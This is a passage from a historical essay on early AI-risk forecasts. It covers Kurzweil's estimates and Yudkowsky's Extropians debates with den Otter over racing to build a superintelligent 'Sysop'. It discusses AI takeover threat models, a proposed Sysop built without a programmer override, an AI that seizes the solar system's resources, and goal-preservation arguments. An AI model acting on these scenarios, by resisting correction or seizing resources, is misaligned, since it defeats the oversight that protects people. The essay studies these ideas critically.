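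If many people had AI of about the same ability, the contest between attackers and defenders might be roughly equal again, as it is with computer viruses. This reply fails if one machine gets far ahead of the rest. Customers are also a weak safeguard, because they can reject only the faults they notice, and an AI that behaved well only while it needed customers would still sell. Human values are not always reassuring either, as Kurzweil's own chapter on the dangers shows when it mentions Stalin's tanks and Hitler's trains.

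Kurzweil raises the objection himself in the same imaginary conversation. When he says that strong AI will help people stay ahead of hostile nanomachines, Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, adds, "Assuming it's on our side," and Kurzweil replies, "Indeed."

### Did he change his estimate?

In *Ray Kurzweil responds to John Brockman's "The Edge" Annual Question of 2007*, Kurzweil (2007) placed optimism between confidence and hope. He was confident that information technology would solve the main problems of energy, health and poverty within twenty years. He was optimistic, but not necessarily confident, that humanity would avoid an existential catastrophe. He was only hopeful that the world would continue to escape another attack as destructive as those of September 11, 2001. This use of "optimistic" fits well with a better than even chance. He singled out nuclear weapons and engineered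 viruses as existential threats and did not mention hostile AI.

Ten years later, Fortune (2017) asked him about Elon Musk's warning that AI threatened human existence. Kurzweil again grouped biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI together, calling them "potentially existential risks". He also said people tend to think the world is getting worse partly because evolution made them sensitive to bad news.

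Kurzweil (2024) wrote about AI in more detail in *The Promise and Peril of AI*. He said that people would be unable to fully understand most of a superintelligent machine's decisions, even if it explained them, just as the best human Go player could not entirely follow a far stronger program. He warned that military powers had strong reasons to race for superintelligence and might neglect safety. He welcomed research on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, and found early government efforts, including the European Union's AI Act, encouraging. But he kept his arguments about the market and about humans merging with machines, and recommended being "cautiously optimistic".

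In the same essay he drew hope from the Cold War. When he was growing up, most people around him thought nuclear war was almost inevitable, but it never happened. He took this as evidence that people can handle dangerous technology responsibly. It is some evidence, but luck could also explain why there was no war. In 2005 Kurzweil had cited a report that President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 33 and 50 percent. If Kennedy was right, luck played a large part in avoiding one.

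According to the jacket of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), from which he adapted the essay, the book argues that people "can and will" transform life profoundly for the better. This is stronger than any odds he had given, though jacket copy is written to sell the book. In the book, he wrote that people would improve their own minds "quickly enough to adapt" to the Singularity. His dates make that look difficult. He expected the first machine additions to human decision-making in the 2030s, but a 2024 TIME profile described human-level AI as possibly only years away. Machines could therefore equal or surpass people while hardly anyone has merged with them. Even if the merger came on time, it might not keep people in charge. Kurzweil expected the machine part of each mind to grow exponentially while the biological part stayed the same, and he asked where human decision-making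 would be once most thinking was done by machine.

He also told the magazine that people had not encountered any risks that would "doom humanity". That statement covers only the dangers met so far, so it is compatible with a large risk from machines that nobody has built yet. In 2025 a Cato Institute review of the book reported the same forecast of a merger in about 2045. Kurzweil does not appear to have published any revised odds since 1999.

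## What odds did Yudkowsky give while he wanted to hurry the Singularity?

In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of survival. A year later he put the chance that a superintelligence designed to protect people would work at 30 percent or more. He posted both figures to the Extropians list, where he was urging other members to help build superhuman AI as fast as possible, before something else killed everyone. When a member asked where the second figure came from, he said he had pulled it out of thin air.

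Yudkowsky wanted to hurry the Singularity before he began using odds to argue for haste. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Interim purpose*, forwarded to the list a message from Tim Freeman, a reader of his website, who disagreed that reaching the Singularity as soon as possible should be the interim goal. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, recalled that he had once been sure superhuman minds would be ethical, and had concluded that he would survive. He was still sure they would be ethical, but now thought that ethical minds might take people apart for their atoms. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" by whether the probabilities were 0 percent or 90. He thought some generation would have to face the choice between Singularity and extinction, and he asked whether it was so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". Six months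 later, his main argument was survival, which could also persuade people who did find that horrible.

### At most 30 percent

Yudkowsky wrote that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". Den Otter, a list member who would argue with him about this for a year, quoted the estimate on 25 March 1999 in order to dispute it. Yudkowsky also gave dates for a seed AI, meaning an AI built to improve itself until it exceeds human intelligence, and for the first human Power. "Power" was the list's word, taken from Vinge's fiction, for a superintelligent being, and a human could become one by uploading and then upgrading.

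| Event | Earliest date | Most realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| Nanowar | 2003 | before 2015 |
| Seed AI passes human intelligence | 2006, by his own project, Elisson | 2020 |
| A human becomes a Power | 2025 | 2040 |

On the realistic dates, nanowar would come at least five years before the AI, so humanity's best hope was that the AI would come early or the war late. Those dates have since passed without either event.

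The other 70 percent or more in Yudkowsky's estimate covers every way humanity might fail to survive, including a hostile AI. He took that possibility seriously in the same message, writing only that AI Powers were not certain to be any more hostile than human ones. Four days later he added that humanity might learn to live with military nanotechnology, get to the verge of creating a seed AI, and then die in a collision with a comet. He never divided the 70 percent among these causes, though some later readers have turned it into a forecast that nanotechnology had a 70 percent chance of killing everyone.

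Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, claimed more carefully that Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to cause human extinction by default. There is good evidence for this. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, projected that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened. But he intended to intervene, so this forecast doesn't measure the same thing as the 30 percent. Garfinkel also quotes a 1999 essay in which Yudkowsky called deliberate misuse of nanotechnology a virtual certainty. But misuse need not cause extinction, and the same essay allowed for several cycles of nanowar and recovery. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky thought that most people on Earth would probably be casualties, but he called the chance that nobody would survive only "significant".

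Another list member, Lyle Burkhead, thought the discussion was as out of touch with reality as Scientology. Yudkowsky replied that there was obviously a 1 percent chance of the Earth being destroyed, so why not 10 percent, or 70, or 95? He said no "mysterious protective field" guarded people from their own mistakes. He was right that a high figure was possible, but that is no reason to choose 70 percent over 10. Somebody could just as well start at 1 percent and ask why not 0.1 percent, or 0.01.

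### Den Otter's alternative

Den Otter agreed that the world was in danger but thought Yudkowsky feared the wrong thing. He wrote that nanotechnology was fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, whereas a contest with a Power would be "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". He considered any Power other than oneself an unacceptable threat, whether it had started as a machine or a human. He therefore thought a rational person would escape into space, perhaps to Mars, continue research on uploading there, and do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself.

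Yudkowsky replied the same day that the chance of a Mars colony in time was effectively zero. (His own *Plan* later included space stations where part of humanity could survive a nanowar, but only as a fallback.) If the only options were grey goo and a Power, he would prefer the Power, because it might be benevolent and the goo could not choose to spare anyone. He also thought den Otter's strategy would defeat itself. If every Power destroyed its rivals, only the first human to become one would win. A random person's chance of being first was one in six billion, and even den Otter's was at most one in a hundred. Everyone who understood this would try to sabotage everyone else, and the resulting delay would make a deadly war more likely.

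Den Otter's partial solution to the problem of sabotage was for a small group to pool its money and brainpower and upload at the same moment. Mike Lorrey, another member, suggested screening the first candidates with lie detectors and interviews. Den Otter expected the most dangerous people to pass, and added that even a kind person might become a genocidal Power.

Yudkowsky concluded that "almost regardless" of whether AI was more likely to be hostile or benevolent, people would have a better chance of getting what they wanted if they created an AI Power as fast as possible.

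### The argument for haste

The argument can be written as a product of two probabilities:

P(humanity survives) ≈ P(AI arrives before nanowar) × P(the AI is benign)

"Benign" here means both well disposed toward people and willing to prevent the war. The product is only approximate because some people might survive a nanowar. It also leaves out the possibility that neither nanoweapons nor Powers will ever exist, but Yudkowsky put the chance of that at practically zero.

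The following numbers are purely illustrative and are not Yudkowsky's:

| Course | AI comes first | AI is benign | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hurry | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Haste, with no loss of safety | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Haste that halves the chance of a benign AI | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

The first two rows show why Yudkowsky could write "almost regardless". If the chance of a benign AI were only 0.1 instead of 0.6, haste would still raise the chance of survival from 5 percent to 8 percent. Haste helps whether a benign AI is likely or unlikely, as long as it doesn't change that likelihood.

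The third row shows that the argument assumes hurrying does not make the AI more dangerous. In this example, haste is worthwhile only if the chance of a benign AI stays above 0.375. If rushing lowered that chance to 0.3, humanity would be worse off than if nobody had hurried.

In October 1999, Yudkowsky gave his reasons for this premise, which he later abandoned. Xiaoguang Li had summarized Yudkowsky's case on a transhumanist list: nanowar was virtually certain, Powers descended from humans would be no more trustworthy than designed ones, and creating a Power first would at least remove the odds against humanity. Yudkowsky accepted the summary and added that if people could create benevolent Powers at all, it would be because nothing stood in the way, and "not because we mounted a heroic effort and overcame the resistance". By that reasoning, having less time would do little harm to the result.

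Two of Yudkowsky's other beliefs supported this. He thought that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code. He also thought that above some level of intelligence, higher than any human's, a mind could see which moral decisions were objectively correct. On that view, a seed AI that became intelligent enough would find the right answer, if there was one, no matter who built it or how quickly.

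By March 2000 he was relying on the builders more than this allows. He was proposing an AI with particular instructions, and wrote that its makers would "have to get it right the first time". When den Otter said this would work only if they could get the basics right, Yudkowsky replied, "I'll answer for that." But if the basics have to be right, it matters how much time there is to check them.

Yudkowsky did have a reason to think that delay could also harm safety. He warned that if people put off building the AI until a war had begun, they might have to rely on untested software "with missiles on the way". This is a good reason to start early, but it supports his further advice to switch the machine on as soon as it was ready only if another year of testing would add more danger than it removed.

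### Why AI and not something else?

*The Plan to Singularity* is Yudkowsky's fullest case for haste. It aims to create an AI and to outrace nanotechnology. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Those dates were his probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not the dates he considered most likely.

He set the deadline by estimating when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate, nobody intervened and none of the other technologies came first to speed it up. His middle estimate for nanotechnology was 2012, with a 65 percent chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015 and a 95 percent chance between 2002 and 2020. After news of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the middle estimate to 2010 or earlier. He estimated 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. To come before nanotechnology, AI would have to arrive about ten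 years sooner than he estimated and uploading about thirty, and he thought uploading was much harder to accelerate.

Burkhead had preferred improving human intelligence to building a separate mind. Yudkowsky answered in April 1999 that he was in a bigger hurry, and that enhancement would take too long because any major improvement would basically have to start in infancy. In the *Plan* he also addressed people who believed Powers descended from humans would be kinder. Even if they were right, he argued, they should not sabotage AI projects, because fighting between the two camps would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely.

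Yudkowsky made up the percentages in an appendix to the *Plan* to illustrate a rule for choosing between actions, so they are not forecasts. The rule is to multiply the value of each possible future by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. In his example, one action has a 30 percent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 percent chance of leading to the Singularity, while another has a 20 percent chance of nanowar and a 45 percent chance of the Singularity. The second action lowers the chance of nanowar by ten percentage points and the chance of the Singularity by five. If all other futures count as zero, it is the better choice whenever nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good.

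Yudkowsky wrote that he had never used this arithmetic. He thought that getting the relative quantities right to within a factor of ten was usually enough for clear advice, and that people should use another method if small adjustments to the model changed the advice. His own argument for haste does badly by that standard, because in the illustration above its advice reverses when the chance of a benign AI falls from 0.6 to just under 0.375, a change of much less than a factor of ten.

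### How likely was a benign Power?

Li doubted that creating a Power would help, because Li saw a more than 99 percent chance that a Power would consider people less significant than people consider virus particles. Li put humanity's chance of surviving a Singularity well below one half. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know, but that he certainly wouldn't put "the probability" below 10 percent or above 60.

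It is unclear which probability he meant. If he meant the chance of survival, he gave humanity 10 to 60 percent. If he meant the chance that Powers would consider people insignificant, he gave people a much more hopeful 40 to 90 percent chance of mattering to them. The two readings overlap only between 40 and 60 percent.

In January 2000 den Otter wrote that, with no hard data either way, people had to assume a 50 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction. "That's good enough for me!" Yudkowsky replied. He reasoned that without Powers a nanowar would wipe everyone out, so an even chance with AI was the better gamble. He also argued that an AI could run on Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM was planning, whereas uploading needed nanotechnology more advanced than the weapons of a nanowar.

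He also questioned whether den Otter would gain anything by becoming the first Power. He argued that if the change could destroy a person's concern for others, it was equally likely to destroy their concern for themselves, and the new Power might overwrite den Otter with something more efficient.

Assuming 50 percent because nobody knows the answer is unreliable, since the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. Someone who listed an AI that kills people, one that ignores them and one that helps them could give each a third for the same reason. The 50 percent figure was useful to Yudkowsky mainly because his opponent had offered it. He could accept nearly any estimate of the risk from AI as long as he believed that people who avoided AI would almost certainly die.

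### The Sysop and the thousand uploads

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, reopened the debate on 12 March with a more specific proposal, the Sysop. Short for "system operator", the Sysop would be a superintelligence that ran the solar system much as an operating system runs a computer. Everyone could upload, upgrade and do what they liked, but they would reach the outside world only through the Sysop, which would stop them from harming one another. He didn't propose to force the Sysop to obey. If advanced minds had no goals of their own to discover, it would continue with its instructions "for lack of anything better to do". He thought it was a realistic possibility that a seed AI with these instructions would be built before 2015, but not that a thousand people would be uploaded simultaneously by then.

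Den Otter called superhuman AI "Russian roulette" and wanted to keep it as a last resort, for example if unstoppable grey goo was eating the planet. Den Otter preferred to practise uploading on rodents, dogs and monkeys, and then have simple software upload the group, perhaps into separate capsules that could be shot into space.

By 13 March Yudkowsky could list as a point of agreement that both men's positions treated an AI's motives as a coin flip. It might be nice, or it might wipe everyone out. The next day he told a member who wrote as sayke that a Sysop might have only a 30 percent chance of working, but that this was better than the 0.1 percent chance of winning a fight among a thousand would-be Powers. An hour later he asked the whole list to imagine two boxes, one offering a 30 percent chance of survival and the other 0.1 percent. He said members should forget their instincts and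 emotions and "think like an AI", because they needed only to know which number was larger.

Yudkowsky gave a figure of 30 percent in both March 1999 and March 2000, but for different things. The first was an upper limit on the chance that humanity would survive everything ahead of it, and the second was a lower limit on the chance that one design, the Sysop, would work. The two estimates are consistent. For example, if a Sysop had a 60 percent chance of working and a 50 percent chance of being ready before a nanowar, and nothing else could save humanity, the overall chance of survival would be 30 percent.

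Yudkowsky derived the 0.1 percent by reasoning that a thousand people could not become Powers at exactly the same moment, that they would fight, and that only one would be left. Since none had any special advantage, each would have one chance in a thousand.

This argument works only if there is a single winner. Yudkowsky granted that all thousand would be safe if the laws of physics gave defence an absolute advantage over attack, but he thought the history of weapons made this extraordinarily unlikely. The figure also depends on the size of the group. In a group of ten, each person would have a 10 percent chance, equal to the lowest figure he would soon accept for the Sysop. The comparison was aimed at a selfish reader, because the figure is one person's chance of survival, whereas a working Sysop would save everybody. An altruist would also need to know how the winning upload was likely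 to treat the rest of humanity.

### Could anyone trust a Sysop?

Den Otter's objections to the Sysop all bear on whether 30 percent was too high. In the simplest, he asked who would monitor the Sysop. Yudkowsky had considered giving its programmers an override but decided against it because he thought the anxiety it would cause was worse than the danger of not having one. Den Otter also feared that an ordinary glitch could change the Sysop's goals. Yudkowsky accepted full responsibility for any failure to make an unbiased engineering estimate of that risk, but he did not give an estimate.

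Den Otter's argument did not require the machine to turn selfish. If the machine kept its original goals, there should be no problem, but if it lost them, destroying humanity might serve whatever goals replaced them. Yudkowsky's usual reply, that it makes no sense to destroy people to protect them, applies only while the machine's goal is to protect people.

Yudkowsky and den Otter also disagreed about how long the danger would last. Yudkowsky thought that if a Sysop did not turn against people in its first few hours, they would be safe forever. Den Otter objected that a few hours were negligible compared with billions of years, and that the longer anyone exists, the more chances there are for something to go wrong. The objection holds if the risk stays constant, since even 1 percent a year leaves almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. But if the risk shrinks fast enough, the total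 risk stays small. A danger of 10 percent on the first day that halves each day after leaves about an 81 percent chance of surviving forever. Yudkowsky expected something like this because he thought a superintelligence would settle all the important questions about its basic goals fairly quickly.

Den Otter suggested making the system safer by building three to ten Sysops and letting them vote, as the computers on a passenger jet do. Yudkowsky thought that a group of minds could do nothing that a well-designed single mind could not. Voting protects a jet when one computer breaks down, but it would help much less against a design mistake, because Sysops with the same faulty goals would all vote the same way.

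Den Otter would still accept a temporary Sysop if uploading and escape into space had clearly failed, and he asked that the final steps be delayed until then. Yudkowsky argued that waiting was risky even for a selfish person, who might be hit by a truck or wake up to find that a secret Chinese nanotechnology project had taken the laboratory apart. He added that governments might ban self-improving software before anyone had built a Sysop. He also mentioned the 150,000 people who die every day, but did not expect den Otter to care.

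### A figure from thin air

Within hours of the message about the two boxes, sayke reversed the odds, giving uploading about a 70 percent chance of working and a Sysop no more than 0.1 percent. Sayke cheerfully admitted inventing these figures and asked where Yudkowsky had got his. Den Otter asked the same question the next day. Yudkowsky answered, "30% I pulled out of thin air," and said the 0.1 percent followed from symmetry.

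Den Otter saw at once that a number from thin air could be anything, including something below 0.1 percent. The 30 percent did not need to be accurate, because the Sysop would still be the better option at anything above 0.1 percent. But Yudkowsky did need a reason to believe the true chance was not tiny.

On 18 March Yudkowsky offered one. He would not defend the 30 percent itself, but he would happily defend a range, and any figure below 10 percent or above 70 would be unjustifiable. (In 2008 he would argue against inventing numbers of this kind.)

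Yudkowsky based the upper limit on "the Fermi Paradox and unknowability". The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that the universe seems old and large enough to have produced many civilizations, yet nobody has found a sign of another one. He had explained its relevance the previous October. He expected at least a few hundred thousand intelligent species to have come before humanity, and could not think of any outcome of a Singularity that could have happened that many times already. He concluded that people were missing some basic part of the question. His argument is a good reason not to be very confident of success, but it does not show why the limit should be 70 percent rather than 50 or 90.

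Yudkowsky reached the lower limit by listing the ways a Sysop could fail. Advanced minds might acquire hostile goals from some outside source, or it might be impossible to give a mind stable goals of the builder's choosing. (He first typed "can" instead of "cannot" in the second case and corrected it later that day.) If neither was true, he wrote, "we win". To put success below 10 percent, a critic would have to show that one of these failures, or their product, was more than 90 percent likely. He thought nobody knew enough to show that.

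This does not follow. Suppose the two failures are independent and each has a 70 percent chance. The Sysop works only if it avoids both, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. The total chance of failure is then 91 percent, although neither failure is close to 90 percent likely on its own. His condition about the product doesn't fix this. If the failures are independent, the product of their probabilities is the chance that both happen, but one is enough to ruin the plan. The product also can't exceed 90 percent unless each probability does.

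How much this matters depends on how far the failures overlap. If they always occurred together, two risks of 70 percent would leave a 30 percent chance of success, his original figure. But he gave no reason to expect this. He also left out at least one other way to fail, where the builders can give the machine stable goals but choose the wrong ones.

Yudkowsky went further and said it would be absurd to put the chance at 1 percent, because that would imply definite knowledge that nobody had. But a person who knows very little can still arrive at an estimate outside the range of 10 to 70 percent. Someone who thought a Sysop had to meet seven independent conditions, and knew too little to give any of them better or worse than even odds, would put its chance below 1 percent. Someone equally ignorant could imagine seven separate designs, any one of which might work, and be very hopeful.

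Yudkowsky's argument with den Otter did not require a lower limit as high as 10 percent, though. Even a 1 percent chance for the Sysop would have been ten times the 0.1 percent chance for a private upload.

### How much is a solar system worth?

In the same message he made the comparison harder for himself by including how much each person stood to gain. With AI, he gave people a 10 to 70 percent chance of getting 10⁴⁷ particles each to compute with. With uploading, he gave a person between one chance in a billion and one in a thousand of getting 10⁵⁶. The larger number is roughly the number of particles in the solar system, and the smaller is one person's share of them. He noted that counting the rest of the galaxy would raise the figures to 10⁵⁸ and 10⁶⁷, which leaves the ratio between them the same.

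| Gamble | Chance | Particles if it succeeds | Expected particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% to 70% | 10⁴⁷ | 10⁴⁶ to 7 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Uploading | one in a billion to one in a thousand | 10⁵⁶ | 10⁴⁷ to 10⁵³ |

On these numbers, uploading has the higher expected value. Its worst case is slightly better than AI's best case, and its best case is ten million times better than AI's worst. Someone who wanted as many particles as possible and looked only at the numbers, as advised, should have sided with den Otter.

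Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on survival mattering much more than how much one owns. He had argued for this five days earlier, writing that a thousand times the mass would not bring anyone a thousand times the fun. If owning the whole solar system would be less than a hundred times as good as owning one share, AI is the better gamble throughout his ranges, because its lowest chance of success is a hundred times the highest chance for uploading. If it would be more than 700 million times as good, uploading is always better. Between those values, the answer depends on which figures one picks from his ranges.

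Den Otter replied that only a superintelligence could know how much fun a thousand times the mass would bring. Yudkowsky pointed out that people have to choose before they become superintelligent, and asked whether den Otter would, at that moment, prefer a guaranteed six-billionth of the solar system or one chance in six billion of getting it all. Both options have the same expected mass. Den Otter chose the guaranteed share, but objected that the example's odds were unrealistically bad and that AI was no sure thing, "just another blind gamble".

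## What changed Yudkowsky's mind, and did his odds change with it?

Yudkowsky stopped trying to hurry the Singularity after he concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have killed everyone. By his own account, this happened in late 2002. He had begun planning in 2000 for the possibility that a machine would not discover morality by itself. In 2001 he published a design for a safe AI, but he was still arguing for speed that year. His main fear moved from nanotechnology to AI. It is unclear whether he also came to think extinction was more likely overall, because he does not appear to have published an overall figure between 2001 and 2005.

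### A machine that would find out what is right

In a series of posts in 2008, Yudkowsky described how he had changed his mind. The posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson had started in 2006. Yudkowsky gave his younger selves names such as Eliezer1997 and wrote about them as if they were other people. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Eliezer1997 believed that any superintelligence would understand what was right better than people do, and would automatically do it.

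The belief rests on three assumptions: that some things really are right, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what they are, and that it would then do them. Yudkowsky argued that people could ignore the possibility that the first is false and plan as though life has a meaning, because if nothing is right or wrong, it makes no difference what an AI does. In 2008 he thought his mistake lay in the third assumption, because he had assumed that whatever is right would also persuade any possible mind.

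In December 2004 Yudkowsky said he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. The phrase makes his old view sound more comforting than it was. By 1998 he thought that an ethical mind might take people apart for their atoms, and in March 2000 he treated an AI's motives as a coin flip. He was still sure that a superintelligence would be moral after he had stopped being sure that a moral one would keep people alive.

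### Goals to fall back on

In 2000 it occurred to Yudkowsky that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His first thought was that if nothing is right, it isn't right to respect their wishes either. But they had a reason to oppose his project and support one that would respect their wishes. He had believed that nobody could have a legitimate quarrel with building a superintelligence, and he found the idea of people fighting over a superintelligence unbearably stupid.

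He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute and would probably prefer to stay alive whatever the truth about morality. Yudkowsky didn't want to take money from someone who would regret giving it if he understood the plan. So he began to work out how programmers could give an AI a fallback morality to follow if it found no other.

On this account, Yudkowsky took his first step toward Friendly AI to repair what looked like a small gap in an argument and to deal fairly with a donor. He had not come to think extinction more likely. But working on the problem made him ask how anyone could write a morality into a machine, a question he had avoided while he expected the machine to find its own morality. In 2008 he thought working on that question had mattered far more than his reasons for starting.

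Messages from the time support the idea but not his whole account. The Sysop he proposed in March 2000 already had a fallback, which was to keep following its instructions if advanced minds had no goals of their own to discover, but the Institute did not exist until July. Atkins may have promised his support earlier, or Yudkowsky may have remembered two separate episodes as one.

In October 2000 Yudkowsky was preparing a section on Friendly AI for his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Ben Goertzel expected a Friendly AI to become more intelligent slowly, while working within the human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very fast takeoff was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. Overdesigning was sensible even for someone who thought Goertzel was probably right, because a design that depends on having time to correct mistakes will fail without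 it.

Others on the Extropians list still saw hastening the Singularity as a way to save lives. One member calculated that if the Extropy Institute made the Singularity happen four days sooner, every ten dollars donated to it would be equivalent to saving six lives. In a message that Atkins quoted, another member, Samantha, objected that it was not at all clear that the Singularity would help billions of people rather than destroy them.

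### *Creating Friendly AI*

The Institute was much more confident on its website than Yudkowsky had been on the mailing list. In October 2000 its best guess was that its AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It answered "Yes" to the question of whether its own design would be friendly. Seven months earlier, Yudkowsky had given the Sysop a 10 to 70 percent chance of working. The "Yes" may have described what the designers intended, but an outside reader would probably have taken it as an assurance.

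In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky set a stricter standard. He defined Friendly AI as producing actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. Such a system might soon become far more intelligent than its makers, so he said they could not rely on it having limited abilities or false beliefs. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force, which left its goals as the makers' main safeguard.

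Declan McCullagh reported on the project for Wired in April 2001, and Yudkowsky complained that the article had too much about him and too little about the design. "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do," he wrote in an email published in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (McCullagh and Yudkowsky, 2001). He wished the article had mentioned probabilistic supergoals. A supergoal is something the AI wants for its own sake. If it is probabilistic, the AI treats its programmers' description of the goal as a good guess that may need correcting. If they later say they worded the goal badly, the AI should take this as information about what they meant, not as an attack.

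He gave the example of a planet where two political factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would choose whichever side was safer, even if its programmers had belonged to the wrong faction. Ideally, it would do the right thing even if every programmer was mistaken about what that was. This keeps part of his 1997 belief, that the machine may know better than its makers, but now they have to build that ability into it.

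He also considered a sceptic's story about an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The AI turns the solar system into computers to work on the problem and kills everyone in the process. Yudkowsky replied that the story is disturbing because everyone who hears it can tell that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. He thought that if an AI fully understood whatever lets people make that judgement, its designers might not need to compromise. But an AI could predict perfectly that people would call its plan unfriendly and still carry it out, unless its goals gave it a reason to stop.

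Yudkowsky's advice about speed had not changed. In the chapter on policy, he marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support with a plus sign. On 30 April 2001 Eugene Leitl, another member of the Extropians list, asked whether people like Yudkowsky habitually let their children play "soccer on a minefield". Leitl wanted everyone to wait until they were ready. Yudkowsky answered that people could minimize risks to human existence but not eliminate them, and that slowing down increased those risks.

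In Yudkowsky's example, one policy has a 1 percent chance of removing all risk and a 99 percent chance of leaving a 60 percent risk, while another always leaves a 20 percent risk. The first policy's average risk is 0.99 × 60, or 59.4 percent, but people who can't tolerate any risk may choose it for its 1 percent chance of complete safety. It would be the better choice only if its chance of removing all risk were above two-thirds. Yudkowsky used these numbers to illustrate a mistake he thought Bill Joy was making, not to estimate the actual danger.

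### Why intelligence does not fix goals

In April 2002 Yudkowsky announced a draft paper on how general intelligence works. A reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that Yudkowsky's plan for an AI looked rather like his account of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind would probably be too difficult to build, because engineers wouldn't understand what they were making.

Yudkowsky changed his mind while writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forces a particular outcome without any thought behind it. Until then he had seen natural selection and human intelligence as opposites. With this effect as a third example, he noticed that all three confine the future to a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process. The definition doesn't include wishes or wisdom, so it gave him no reason to expect that a powerful optimizer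 would reconsider what it was doing.

The point is easier to see in the rule for choosing between actions that Yudkowsky had illustrated in the *Plan*:

chosen action = the action for which the sum of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome) is highest

P is the machine's estimate of how likely each outcome is, and U, its utility function, scores how much it prefers that outcome. Greater intelligence improves P and lets the machine consider more actions, but nothing in the formula improves U. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search will find good ways to lose, and a faster computer will make the program better at losing.

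Yudkowsky then looked again at his 1997 design and saw that it would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". It would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. He didn't explain why, and a commenter complained about the missing steps. The likely reason is that an AI still looking for the right goal does best to collect things that would help with almost any goal, including the material in human bodies. If it never finds the right goal, or finds one that has no effect on its behaviour, it will keep collecting.

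Yudkowsky later explained on his website why a machine able to rewrite itself is unlikely to replace a bad goal with a better one. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because the present Gandhi doesn't want people killed. A machine would similarly judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had, so it would tend to keep them, whether they were good or terrible.

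Another commenter, Roko, objected that not every intelligent mind works like the formula, and Yudkowsky agreed that humans don't. His argument still holds, because the old belief was about every possible superintelligence, so one exception refutes it. But one exception doesn't show that the machines people are likely to build would be dangerous. The Institute's circle developed the case that they would be over the following years.

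### Why the best available plan may not be safe

In his April 2001 email, Yudkowsky told McCullagh that he was acting because his plan led to "the greatest available probability of success", not necessarily because he forecast a large one. He later gave up this reasoning. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled looking back at his careful arguments for continuing at full speed and seeing that even the best course of action could kill him.

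Yudkowsky said he was "not being graded on a curve", meaning that a choice could be better than the alternatives and still not be safe. Of the two boxes he described to the Extropians list in March 2000, the one with a 30 percent chance of survival was far better than the one with a 0.1 percent chance, but it still left a 70 percent chance of death.

If those were the only options, people should still have taken the 30 percent. But a comparison covers only the options somebody has thought of, and his two boxes did not include leaving the machine unbuilt until someone knew how to make it safe. Someone pleased to have found the best plan may stop looking for another option, even though a 70 percent chance of death is a good reason to keep looking.

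Yudkowsky concluded that his younger self could have been saved only by refusing to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". He compared proceeding without that knowledge to stepping where there might be a landmine, much as Leitl had in 2001. As a general rule, this is the intolerance of risk that he had criticized in his reply to Leitl. If a deadly war is coming, it may kill people before they reach the certainty they are waiting for.

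The two positions are easier to reconcile given how dangerous he thought the particular machine was. A design with a 30 percent chance of working may be worth launching early if the likely alternative is nanowar, but if the design is certain to kill everyone, waiting is better even if nanowar is 90 percent likely. He could therefore have kept weighing one risk against another and still reached the opposite conclusion once he saw that his 1997 design had no chance of working.

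He also rejected an argument from ignorance that he had once used. When he warned other AI builders that their designs would fail, they told him that he couldn't be sure. In March 2000 he had argued that nobody knew enough to put the Sysop's chance below 10 percent. By 2008 he thought that safe designs were a very small fraction of all possible designs. If that is right, people who don't know which designs are safe will almost certainly choose an unsafe one, so their ignorance is a reason for pessimism.

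The builders also replied that if a careful project slows down, careless ones will finish first, an argument he admitted he used to make too. He thought losing to a rival frightened them in a way that killing six billion people by mistake did not. That may explain why the argument is popular, but it doesn't refute it. If a careless project really is about to succeed, a safer one may be right to race it, provided its own design has a reasonable chance of working.

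### How well do the dates hold up?

Yudkowsky was twenty-nine when he wrote the autobiographical posts of 2008. He warned that he could hardly bear to reread his old work and was not sure what order events had happened in, "let alone what year". He was also using his past to teach a lesson, which gave him a reason to make his younger self look foolish. The later book edition of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* also replaces "Singularity" with "intelligence explosion" in places.

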